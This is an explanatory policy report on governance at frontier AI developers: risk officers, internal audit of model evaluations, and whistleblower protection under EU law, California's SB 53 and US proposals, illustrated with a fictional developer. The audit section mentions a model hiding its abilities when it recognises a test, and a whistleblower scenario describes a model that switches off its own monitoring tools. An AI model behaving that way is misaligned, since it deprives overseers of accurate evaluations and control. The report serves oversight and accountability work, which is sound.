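A sceptic can reasonably say that independence works in banks because banks can measure losses, must fund themselves partly with capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer), and have supervisors who know them well. AI developers have none of these, so a protected risk officer at Gannet might cost money without reducing risk.

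Credit risk is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. A bank that lends €100 million at a 1% risk of losing all of it has an expected loss of €1 million, and over many loans it can find out whether the 1% was right. Suppose Gannet's testers find that a model helped 3 of 50 novices complete a step in making a pathogen. No accepted formula converts that result into expected deaths, and we hope there will never be enough cases to check such an estimate. So an officer who is too cautious, or not cautious enough, may go uncorrected for years.

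But banks also give independence to functions that deal with risks that are hard to measure. Compliance officers have the same protection as heads of risk, although the danger of a money-laundering scandal is also largely a matter of judgement. The BIS, which hosts the world's main committee of bank supervisors, counts compliance and audit as control functions alongside risk management, and all three are independent from management. If anything, weak measurement makes independence more useful. When the evidence settles a question, it matters little who answers it, but when a result can reasonably be read in two ways, people tend to choose the reading that suits them, as Silicon Valley Bank did even with a risk it could calculate.

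A stronger objection is that the AI Office has no equivalent of bank capital requirements. EU supervisors regularly review each bank through the supervisory review and evaluation process (SREP), which A&O Shearman's *EBA final revised guidelines on SREP and supervisory stress testing* (2026) describes as combining their findings into a comprehensive assessment. If governance is weak, they can require the bank to hold more capital. They can adjust this penalty by degrees, and the bank's owners pay it long before anything goes wrong. New SREP guidelines apply from January 2027, and Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA updates SREP guidelines* (2026) describes them as more risk-focused and proportionate. The AI Office can fine a company or restrict its model, but it has no mild, continuous way to make poor governance costly. Compulsory insurance could do some of this, though insurers would have the same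 measurement problem.

The European Central Bank has a dedicated team for each of the roughly 110 large banking groups it supervises directly. The AI Office has only a small safety unit, which cannot judge whether a risk officer is good at the job or notice that colleagues have stopped inviting the officer to meetings. But it can check that a company's rules require the directors to approve the officer's dismissal, and it can ask for the board minutes when the post changes hands.

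The objection therefore rules out applying all of bank regulation to AI developers, but it is a weak argument against the rules on dismissal, access to the board, pay and double roles, which are easy to adopt and fairly easy to check. The suitability checks and personal fines would need new legislation and a much larger regulator. Until then, only an AI developer's own directors can overrule the appointment of an unsuitable risk officer, and they may not be much of a check at a company where the founders choose them.

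## Proposals for internal audit inside AI developers

Part-time directors get most of their information about risk from the executives they are supposed to check. Other industries deal with this through internal audit. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies should do the same. In December 2025, Francesca Gomez and four colleagues worked out the practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

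### What auditors would add to model evaluations

At Gannet, the risk officer tells the directors how dangerous a model is, and the head of internal audit advises them on how far to trust that assessment. The Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2024), the professional code for the UK and Ireland, describes part of internal audit's job as assessing whether managers identify all significant risks and report them properly to the board.

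Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's evaluations may mislead the board, and suggests what auditors could do about each:

- The company may never have tested for a particular ability. Auditors could examine how it chose its tests and find out what other developers test for.
- A laboratory result may say little about how the model behaves in real use. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, to see how well the tests generalise.
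- The people who build a model often test it during training, and they have reasons to play down bad results. Auditors could sit in on the discussions and challenge biased readings.
- Most tests record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that recognised a test could hide its abilities. Auditors with enough expertise could test for deception themselves.

The first suggestion suits auditors best, because nobody can spot a missing test by reading the results of the others. The last two suit them less well. An auditor who argues over a result before a launch has taken part in the decision and can no longer give the directors an independent opinion of it. It would be safer for auditors to observe these discussions and take any objection to the risk committee, and to check the evaluators' deception tests rather than run them.

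Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Because pausing development would be so expensive, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett thinks auditors could use interviews, documents and attendance at meetings to find out whether staff are treating the policy as a formality. Tern's auditor found two premature releases this way that no test of the model would have revealed.

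Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. But this may be because well-run companies hire better auditors. Much of this research is also about money, which is easier to check than how dangerous a model is.

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the people doing it. The article illustrates the friction with GPT-4, which OpenAI spent six months testing and improving before release. Auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment, and repeating it might have taken weeks or months more. Schuett considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The Bard example is weak support,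 because an audit of risk management would not necessarily have caught a chatbot's factual error. The case for delay is stronger when the danger falls on people outside the company.

### What the auditors examine

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which auditors can work.

| Level | What auditors check | How long findings stay useful | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and safeguards block harmful answers | Shortest | Highest |
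| System | Access controls, monitoring, protection of model weights, response to incidents | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, what they know, and whether warnings reach them | Longest | Lowest |

Model-level audits are the most direct because they examine the source of the danger. But a new model or a new way to bypass safeguards can make their findings obsolete, and they need scarce specialists at the same time as colleagues want to launch. Governance-level audits rely mainly on interviews and documents, and their findings last longer because companies seldom change who makes which decisions. But a company can appear well run in its documents while its technical controls fail. Equifax, an American credit agency, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet it left a known software flaw unrepaired and attackers exploited it.

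System-level audits can show whether Gannet would notice someone getting round its safeguards, but not how often people would succeed. IT auditors already have many of the skills these audits need. For a developer starting from nothing, the system and governance levels look like the better place to start, since many companies already pay outsiders to test their models. OpenAI's main failures before the Hugging Face break-in were also at these levels, in monitoring and passing warnings upwards.

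### Staffing, frequency and access

Auditors on a company's own staff know how it works and can work within its security systems, but outsiders may not believe them. Moving a safety researcher into audit brings expertise, but the researcher may end up judging controls they helped to design. The Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards presume a conflict of interest for twelve months after such a move.

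An outside firm can start quickly and brings established methods, but it may hope to sell the company consulting, and it must either receive a great deal of sensitive information or work without it. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is a shared arrangement, in which an employee serves as chief auditor, plans the work and brings in specialists where needed. The company must then be clear about who is responsible for each finding, or each group can leave problems to the other. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024. Tern could also begin by outsourcing all its internal audit.

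Deciding how often to audit partly means deciding how often to revise the audit plan. The professional standards require a fresh risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. This takes little work, mostly by the chief auditor. Repeating the audits themselves takes much more, because engineers have to stop their own work to answer questions and find records. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, about three would come out between yearly audits.

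They therefore treat yearly audits as a minimum for high-risk areas and would repeat an audit sooner after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in ability. A company can also order an unscheduled review, which takes six to eight weeks and supports narrower conclusions. Software can check some controls continuously, for example by testing whether a monitoring system records everything it should, but that software also needs to be audited.

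Access is the hardest of the four choices. Auditors normally expect to see everything they need, but model weights are dangerous to share. The paper sorts the evidence into four groups:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes;
- procedural, such as instructions and descriptions of controls;
- operational, such as interviews and incident records;
- technical, such as test results, logs and the weights.

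An auditor can judge from written procedures whether a control is well designed, but can tell only from records and interviews whether staff use it. An auditor with enough evidence gives *reasonable assurance*, while one with less may give only *limited assurance* and should explain what was missing.

A company can reduce the security risk by letting auditors read sensitive material in a "clean room", an isolated computer system from which they cannot copy anything. It can also limit the time and the number of queries, as OpenAI did when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. These precautions make sense for model weights and detailed attack methods, but security is a weak reason to withhold board minutes, which carry little risk and which auditors need even to plan their work.

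### Gannet's audit plan for one year

Gannet's six auditors have about 1,200 working days a year between them. Training, planning and checking on earlier findings take 400, which leaves 800 for audits. The head of internal audit starts from a list of risks ranked by likelihood and harm. For each serious risk, the auditors list the steps that could lead to it and the control that should interrupt each step. These controls are the candidates for an audit, and the risk committee approves the final plan.

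| Quarter | Subject | Level | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests of hacking ability | Model | 100 |
| 1 | Whether launches waited for the risk officer's review | Governance | 60 |
| 2 | Safeguards against hacking requests | Model | 100 |
| 2 | Staff access to unreleased models | System | 80 |
| 3 | Response to incidents | System | 80 |
| 3 | Tests of hacking ability, repeated for a new model | Model | 100 |
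| 4 | Protection of model weights | System | 90 |
| 4 | The risk officer's requests for staff and chips | Governance | 40 |
| Any | Reserve for unscheduled reviews | Any | 150 |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* includes an invented audit plan for Gannet. The plan allows 100 days each for hacking tests and safeguards, and 80 for incident response. Nearly half of the 650 scheduled days go to three model-level audits, which illustrates how quickly audits at that level use up a small team's time.

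The audit of incident response checks whether, if a model does something dangerous during a test, a person who can stop the test hears about it in time. The auditors first read the incident policy and the instructions for on-call engineers. An engineer who gets a severe alert must phone a named research manager within 30 minutes. The instructions specify who may stop a test but not who may restart it, which is a design flaw even if everybody follows them.

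Next they check what people did. Gannet had 140 severe alerts in the past year, and the auditors pick 25 at random. If engineers mishandle one alert in ten, a sample of 25 has a more than 90% chance of including a mishandled one, compared with about 65% for a sample of ten. The auditors compare the time of each alert with the phone records and find that in four of the 25 cases nobody called. When they interview the engineers involved, all four say they thought the rule applied only to attacks from outside.

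The auditors then try to reconstruct the four cases. In three of them, the system had already deleted the model's messages, which it keeps for only 30 days. Gannet therefore could not have done the root cause analysis that the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires after a serious incident, which must include the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. The Code also requires companies to keep the incident information they gather for at least five years, but that does not help if they delete the evidence before gathering it.

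Managers see a draft so that they can correct errors and propose remedies, but they cannot remove a finding. The risk committee receives this summary:

| Finding | Rating | Agreed action | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 4 of 25 severe alerts, nobody told a manager who could stop the test | High | Rewrite the rule, train all on-call staff, and pause a test automatically if nobody calls within 30 minutes | Head of research, 30 days |
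| Logs disappeared before anyone could investigate | High | Keep all records linked to a severe alert until an investigator releases them | Head of security, 14 days |
| No rule on who may restart a test | Medium | Require the risk officer's agreement | Chief risk officer, 30 days |

Below the table, the auditors write that they examined how staff handled alerts but not whether the monitoring tool missed anything. This limit matters because an audit of existing alerts would not necessarily have revealed the lack of monitoring in OpenAI's hacking tests. Gannet's directors could use some of the 150 reserve days to check for similar gaps.

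The auditors can check another sample of alerts after 30 days and tell the committee if nothing has changed, but they cannot stop a test or force the head of research to meet the deadline. Their influence therefore depends on whether the directors act.

### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the chief auditor

The Global Internal Audit Standards partly fill the gap that Measure 8.1 leaves on the chief auditor's independence. They require the board to authorise the chief auditor's appointment and removal, and to give the auditor chances to speak to it without managers present. But the board only has to give senior management its views on the auditor's pay, so a developer could follow the standards and still let the chief executive set the auditor's bonus. Gannet's directors should set that bonus themselves.

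These rules would not prevent every kind of pressure. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and calls independence an ongoing challenge for any audit function. Career hopes could also affect auditors, as they did HBOS's risk directors.

Giving auditors other duties also weakens them. *New internal audit code to strengthen corporate governance*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, warns that auditors cannot easily do their job if they also run compliance, investigations or cybersecurity. This complicates Schuett's idea that internal audit could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. Auditors could receive a concern and take it straight to the board, but if they ran every investigation, nobody independent would be left to check how the company handles complaints.

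Founder-led companies may resist these proposals. Schuett observes that AI developers have generally disliked formal processes and may see no need to support an auditor. Founders can accept some kinds of internal audit, since Meta has had an internal audit function for years while Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of its votes. But auditing Meta's accounts does not challenge Zuckerberg's product decisions, whereas an audit of AI launches would often examine a decision the founder made personally.

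Where founders also elect the directors, the auditor may ultimately report to the people being audited. At Anthropic, a chief auditor who reported to the safety and risk committee would be fairly independent of the founders, because the Trust elected both of the committee's members. Companies without a body like the Trust could promise to tell the AI Office whenever a chief auditor leaves and let the auditor explain why. Founders could still dismiss the auditor, but the AI Office would know about it.

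### Whether auditors can judge technical claims

Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests hiring from both professions and training each group in the other's work. This shortage is less of a problem because much of an audit takes patience more than exceptional technical skill. At Gannet, for example, any careful person could have found the missing phone calls.

Hacking tests are harder to audit. A general auditor can check whether the testers used a version of the model that does not refuse requests, whether they ran as many attempts as planned, and whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing the results. But a specialist has to judge whether the test measures hacking ability. The specialist does not always need access to the model. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether outsiders could retrain one of its open models for dangerous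 purposes, and made recommendations from the documentation alone.

More fundamentally, auditors need a standard to compare a company with. Accountants have detailed standards, while methods for judging AI risk are still changing and may be out of date by the time an auditor has learned them. It is therefore much easier for Gannet's auditors to show that the company broke its own rules than to show that the rules are too weak. A developer with vague rules would get better audit reports than one with strict rules, unless the auditors also assessed the rules.

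### Internal audit beside external assurance

Outside reviewers are the natural check on internal auditors who have become too close to management, and the public has more reason to believe them. But they usually come for a short time with a narrow brief, whereas an internal team can return every quarter to see whether anything has changed. Internal and outside reviewers also need to share a plan and use the same terms. Otherwise the directors may get two reassuring reports, one on the model and one on the safety policy, without learning that nobody checked whether staff followed the policy. If a developer could have only one, an internal auditor who reported to independent directors and could hire outsiders would probably give those directors more useful information. Regulators and the public would probably learn more from outside reviewers, because internal audit reports normally stay inside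 the company.

### Developers with an internal audit function

In the 2024 version of the article, Schuett wrote that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function. By late 2026, the clearest public exception was Microsoft, whose framework is subject to internal audit. Microsoft's *Internal Audit*, a marketing document, describes a company-wide team that reviews high-risk areas every year and covers broader areas over a two-year cycle. The document does not specify whether frontier AI counts as high-risk.

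Anthropic also has an internal audit team, but the public evidence about it concerns the company's finances. Until May 2026 Anthropic was advertising for a *Head of IT SOX* on its "Internal Audit SOX team", with pay of $300,000 to $360,000. SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The person hired would lead a compliance programme from within internal audit. ICAEW warns about this sort of double role, although it is common in companies preparing to go public.

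For systemic risk, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for quarterly updates to the board on staff reports of possible breaches, but gives internal auditors no role in checking how the company handled them. To change this, Anthropic could build on the advertised job, which focused on general IT controls, such as who can enter a system or change its software. Auditors who can test these controls when auditing the accounts could also test who has access to an unreleased model.

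## Whistleblower protection for AI developers' staff under EU law

If Gannet's directors ignored an internal auditor's finding, the AI Office would probably learn of it only from somebody who worked there. People are more willing to speak if their employer cannot punish them for it, and in the EU the main protection is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. Since 2 August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. On paper it protects an evaluator with an Irish contract fairly well. It does not protect one who works on a Californian contract in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

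### What the directive requires

The Whistleblower Directive binds member states, which had to write it into their own laws by December 2021. An employee who goes to court therefore relies on the national law, which may give more or less protection than the EU text.

The directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work. That includes employees, the self-employed, trainees, shareholders, directors and people who work for a contractor or supplier, as well as former staff and job applicants. It also protects people who help with a report, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for it. At Gannet it would cover an evaluator, a tester from an outside firm, and an outside director who thought the executives were misleading the risk committee.

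A *breach* is an act or omission that is unlawful under the EU rules the directive covers, or that defeats their purpose, even if it complies with their wording. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe, at the time, that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope, but they don't need proof. They can report reasonable suspicions, attempts to conceal a breach, and breaches that have not happened yet but very likely will. Countries must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

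A company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential, and an impartial person or department must follow up on reports. Companies with 50 to 249 workers, such as Tern with its 150 staff, may share the resources for receiving and investigating reports. Each country must also designate authorities to take external reports, and people may go to them without telling their employer first. Governments must encourage people to use the internal channel first, but only where it can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation.

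Going public is riskier because the directive protects it only under certain conditions. It protects someone who has already reported to an authority, with or without trying the company first, and has seen no appropriate action within the deadline. It also protects someone who goes public at once because they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, for example because the damage would be irreversible. The same applies if they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because somebody may destroy the evidence. Suppose an engineer learns on Friday that Gannet will publish a dangerous model's weights on Monday, in breach of the AI Act. Gannet could never take the weights back, so the engineer has a good case for calling a journalist that weekend. If the only problem were an authority's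 slow reply, the engineer would have to wait until the deadline had passed.

The ban on retaliation is broad and covers dismissal, demotion, bad references, withheld training, blacklisting across an industry and compulsory psychiatric referral, as well as threats of retaliation. In court, the person has to show only that they made a report and suffered some detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds. This helps an evaluator a good deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about why a manager gave a bad rating. Member states must also provide full compensation and penalise retaliation, hindering a report and bringing vexatious lawsuits.

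A confidentiality agreement does not block a report that meets these conditions, even if the information includes trade secrets. Employees cannot sign these rights away in an employment contract or an agreement to send future disputes to private arbitration. The main limit is that the person must have reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An evaluator who sends the AI Office a suppressed test report and the emails about it should be protected, but would have trouble justifying the disclosure of the model's weights. The directive does not excuse a crime committed to obtain the information, such as hacking a colleague's account. It also leaves the rules on classified information in place, which could matter if a developer works with a government to test for weapons-related abilities.

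### Article 87 and the year without it

Article 87 of the AI Act, a single sentence, applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* shows. It took effect a year after developers' duties did, so during that year staff who witnessed a breach of Article 55 would have had no express protection for reporting it.

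The directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, privacy and the security of information systems, so an employee who reported that a developer was leaking users' data could rely on it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people inside AI companies, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, which would have brought all of it within the directive from the start. The argument has some force, since much of the Act borrows from product safety law. But the directive covers only the product safety laws listed in its annex, and legislators would have had little need for Article 87 if they thought the AI Act was already included.

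The gap may still matter to a few people. An evaluator who reported a breach of the Act in May 2026 and lost their job in September might not be protected, because protection under the directive depends on what they reasonably believed about its scope when they reported.

Koivula and Koch, in their guide to the directive for people in AI companies, warn that member states may also take time to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. Some of those laws were already unclear about their scope. In its 2024 review, the Commission criticised countries that referred to the directive as a whole instead of listing the areas it covers, because this left people unsure what they could report (EU Monitor, *Annexes to COM(2024)269*, 2024). A judge could use Article 87 to interpret an unclear national law, but an employee deciding whether to report would prefer not to rely on that.

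### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its own whistleblowing channel on 24 November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it to send a report and documents in any EU language, anonymously if they wish. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where they can answer the AI Office's questions without giving a name.

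| Where the person reports | Acknowledgement | Feedback on action |
|---|---|---|
| The company's internal channel | 7 days | 3 months |
| A national authority | 7 days | 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |
| The AI Office's tool | 7 working days, then 14 working days to learn whether the AI Office is competent | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |

Pingen (2026) reports the AI Office's deadlines in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They are the Office's own commitments, because the directive sets deadlines only for companies and national authorities.

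AIWI reports that three staff members receive all reports made through the AI Office's whistleblower channel, and that they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with anyone else. AIWI thinks these rules are stricter than those of other EU-level channels, though it advised the AI Office on the channel's policies and admits that it cannot verify how they work in practice. By contrast, complainants who use the AI Office's two complaint channels must give their names, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. When a company complains about the provider of a model it builds on, the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the provider can get access to the file to defend itself.

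No software can guarantee anonymity. If only four people at Gannet saw a test result, managers can guess who passed it on. The directive still protects someone who reported anonymously if the employer later identifies them, but people it does not cover may have no protection other than secrecy.

The Commission's page doesn't say how often the channel is used. Member states must send the Commission any yearly statistics they have on reports to national authorities, but the AI Office has no such duty. It could publish a yearly total without exposing anyone. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether developers' staff trust the channel or even know about it.

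### Three people report the same result

Suppose Gannet tests a model it already sells in the EU and finds that the model gives novices real help in making a pathogen. The head of product deletes the result from the risk assessment before the AI Office sees it. Three people who worked on the test send the original to the AI Office: an evaluator in Dublin, an evaluator in San Francisco and a self-employed contractor in London. Gannet works out who they are, dismisses both evaluators and ends the contractor's contract.

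All three had good grounds to suspect a breach, because Article 55 requires Gannet to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it can't do that honestly while hiding the worst result. They differ in what they can do about losing their work.

The Dublin evaluator has an Irish employment contract and is in the best position. Under the directive, a report to a relevant EU body counts the same as a report to a national authority, so she did not have to approach Gannet or an Irish regulator first. An Irish court should presume that Gannet retaliated. Koivula and Koch still expect the strongest protection to come from national authorities, which can refer a case to the EU. A cautious evaluator could therefore send the same documents to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner. This would take little effort, although when Koivula and Koch wrote, Ireland had not yet designated a specialised body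 for reports about AI.

The San Francisco evaluator works for Gannet's American parent on a Californian contract. He may use the tool, and the AI Office will try to keep his name secret, but AIWI is clear that he gets no EU protection against retaliation. California's SB 53 protects risk evaluators who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to the AI Office. He would have done better to tell the attorney general too. If Gannet's shares are listed and the hidden result misled its shareholders, he might also qualify for protection under the whistleblower programme of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but only through a separate procedure. A fellow evaluator on loan from Dublin who still had an Irish contract would be much safer, since Koivula and Koch consider the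 law that governs the working relationship decisive and citizenship irrelevant.

The contractor's position is doubtful. The directive covers self-employed people, but the United Kingdom has left the EU. If her contract is with Gannet's Irish subsidiary under Irish law, she has a decent claim, though she may have to pursue it in another country. If English law governs the contract, she has to rely on the UK's whistleblowing rules in the Employment Rights Act 1996. Those rules cover many contractors but not everyone who runs their own business, and protection is easier to get for reports to the company or an officially listed UK regulator than for reports to a foreign regulator.

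| | Evaluator in Dublin | Evaluator in San Francisco | Contractor in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the AI Office's tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU protection against retaliation | Clear | Absent | Doubtful; depends on the law of the contract |
| Effect of a confidentiality agreement | Cannot block the report | EU law offers no defence | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Useful second report | Protected Disclosures Commissioner | California's attorney general | Gannet itself, or a listed UK regulator |

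The Dublin evaluator has a weaker case if Gannet hides the result before the release. Gannet would cite the Act's exemption for testing before release (Article 2(8) in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and say that it had not yet broken any rule. With the launch three weeks away, she could reply that the directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur, and that releasing the model on a falsified assessment would be one. That reply is less convincing if the launch is a year away, and it fails if Gannet never intends to release the model.

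### A grave risk that breaks no rule

Now suppose that Gannet uses an unreleased model internally to write software, and the Dublin evaluator finds that the model sometimes switches off the tools that monitor it. Gannet's executives read her report, record it accurately, hide nothing and decide to keep using the model. She thinks they are making a catastrophic mistake.

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The whistleblower's best argument is that she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information falls within the directive's scope, and when lawyers disagree about the scope, it is hard to call her belief unreasonable. She could also argue that Gannet is defeating the purpose of the AI Act, but that argument is weaker because a court may find that Gannet is doing what the exemption allows.

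The AI Office invites reports that the law does not clearly protect, including reports of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. The evaluator could report such an activity in good faith and then learn that it involved no breach, so the directive did not apply. The non-retaliation indicator in Measure 8.3 does not require a breach, but she cannot sue to enforce it.

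National law may help an employee, because member states can protect more than the directive requires. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act also covers dangers to people's health or safety, whether or not the company has broken a rule. Someone doing the same job in another member state might have no such protection. To avoid misleading people, the AI Office could state on the first page of its reporting tool that some of the reports it welcomes may carry no protection against retaliation.

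### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

The clearest case of a developer discouraging criticism also involved risks that broke no law. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements that May. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but such a threat will silence people who believe it, even if the company never carries it out.

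In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal conduct, while nobody yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies for four things:

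- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- a culture in which staff can criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

EU law would have given a person in Kokotajlo's position only part of this. If he had worked on an Irish contract, OpenAI could not have used the agreement to stop him from reporting a breach of a covered EU rule. But OpenAI could still have tried to enforce the agreement when he called the company reckless without alleging a breach, which was closer to what the letter's signatories wanted to say. The agreement would probably not have counted as retaliation, since OpenAI asked people who had reported nothing to sign it. However,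 member states must also penalise attempts to hinder reporting.

A more recent dispute shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case, and others in the company will notice that. Under the directive, OpenAI would have had to prove its reasons for dismissing her if her objections counted as a report of a breach. If they were only a disagreement about a legal product, she would still have had to prove retaliation.

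### What developers promise now

Several developers have since put promises in writing. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, which bars retaliation and offers staff an anonymous hotline. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in July 2024 and added a promise about them to its scaling policy that October. It also lets staff bypass its Responsible Scaling Officer when reporting concerns. Microsoft protects purely internal complaints.

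These promises cover some people whom the directive might not. The evaluator in San Francisco and the one in Dublin whose employer had broken no rule could both invoke them. The promises partly meet the letter's first two requests, but they do not clearly protect anyone who publishes confidential information as a last resort. That was the most ambitious request and the one that companies have most reason to resist.

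A company can also rewrite its policy or, as the Future of Life Institute found, fail to follow it. It also usually investigates complaints about its own conduct. A developer that was serious about its promise could put it in every employment contract, so that a court could enforce it. It could also apply the directive's rule on proof to staff worldwide, which would be little burden if it never retaliates.

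### SB 53 and the proposals in Congress

California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025, and the employee protections have applied since January 2026. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final version covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes evaluators but excludes outside contractors, and it may exclude a network engineer who notices a model behaving strangely.

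To be protected under SB 53, an employee's safety warning must also concern a risk that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, unless the employee is reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. An evaluator's warning that a model might help someone kill ten people would not meet this threshold, and it's hard to see how the evaluator could estimate the number of deaths in advance.

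In other respects California is stricter than the EU. Its large developers must give anyone who reports internally a monthly update, whereas the directive allows three months. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

| | EU directive | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
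|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone with a work connection, including contractors and former staff | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | AI employees, and contractors in the 2026 version |
| What | Breaches of covered EU rules or of their purpose | Catastrophic risks, or breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger |
| Outside recipients | National authorities and EU bodies; the public on conditions | The state's attorney general or a federal authority | US authorities |
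| Status | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | Applies since January 2026 | Not law |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass in some form. A wider bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower provisions. In October the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, was still pressing Congress to pass Grassley's bill.

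The bill's main advance is that it would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Federal employees have had this protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before it applies. In their hypothetical example, an OpenAI employee foresees the break-in at Hugging Face and warns a government body. It is unclear whether current American law would have protected that employee. Koch, one of the three writers, founded AIWI and has campaigned for such laws, but their account of this gap in the law is consistent with the "right to warn" letter and the narrow wording of SB 53.

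Developers could object that "substantial and specific" is vague and that staff would send trade secrets to the government over every technical disagreement. But to meet the "specific" requirement, an employee would need to point to a particular danger and not just a general fear of AI. The bill also concerns warnings to people who can act on them, and officials can keep trade secrets that a newspaper would publish. The same wording would suit EU law, where it would protect the Dublin evaluator who worries about a model in internal use.

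For now, protection for American staff depends heavily on the state where they work. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

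### How well the directive works

All 27 member states now have a whistleblower law, but EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) considers none of them fully compliant. Only four countries met the December 2021 deadline. The Commission opened proceedings against 24, and the EU's Court of Justice fined six for the delay, including Germany and Poland. As Nowers describes in *Conformity Check*, the Commission's July 2024 review of 24 countries' laws found many provisions that fell short of the directive. But by April 2026 the Commission had taken no enforcement action over them.

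The most detailed comparison comes from the Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network, two groups that support whistleblowers. They scored each country's law against 20 standards of best practice. The average score was 14.2, with a range of 10 to 18. Nowers (2026), in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, describes the laws as strong on the early stages of a whistleblowing case and weak on the later ones. National laws do well on who can report and on banning gag orders, with compliance of around 90%, but worse on what helps someone win a case and recover what they lost. Almost half of the countries fail to provide proper interim relief, so a dismissed evaluator could spend years in court without a salary.

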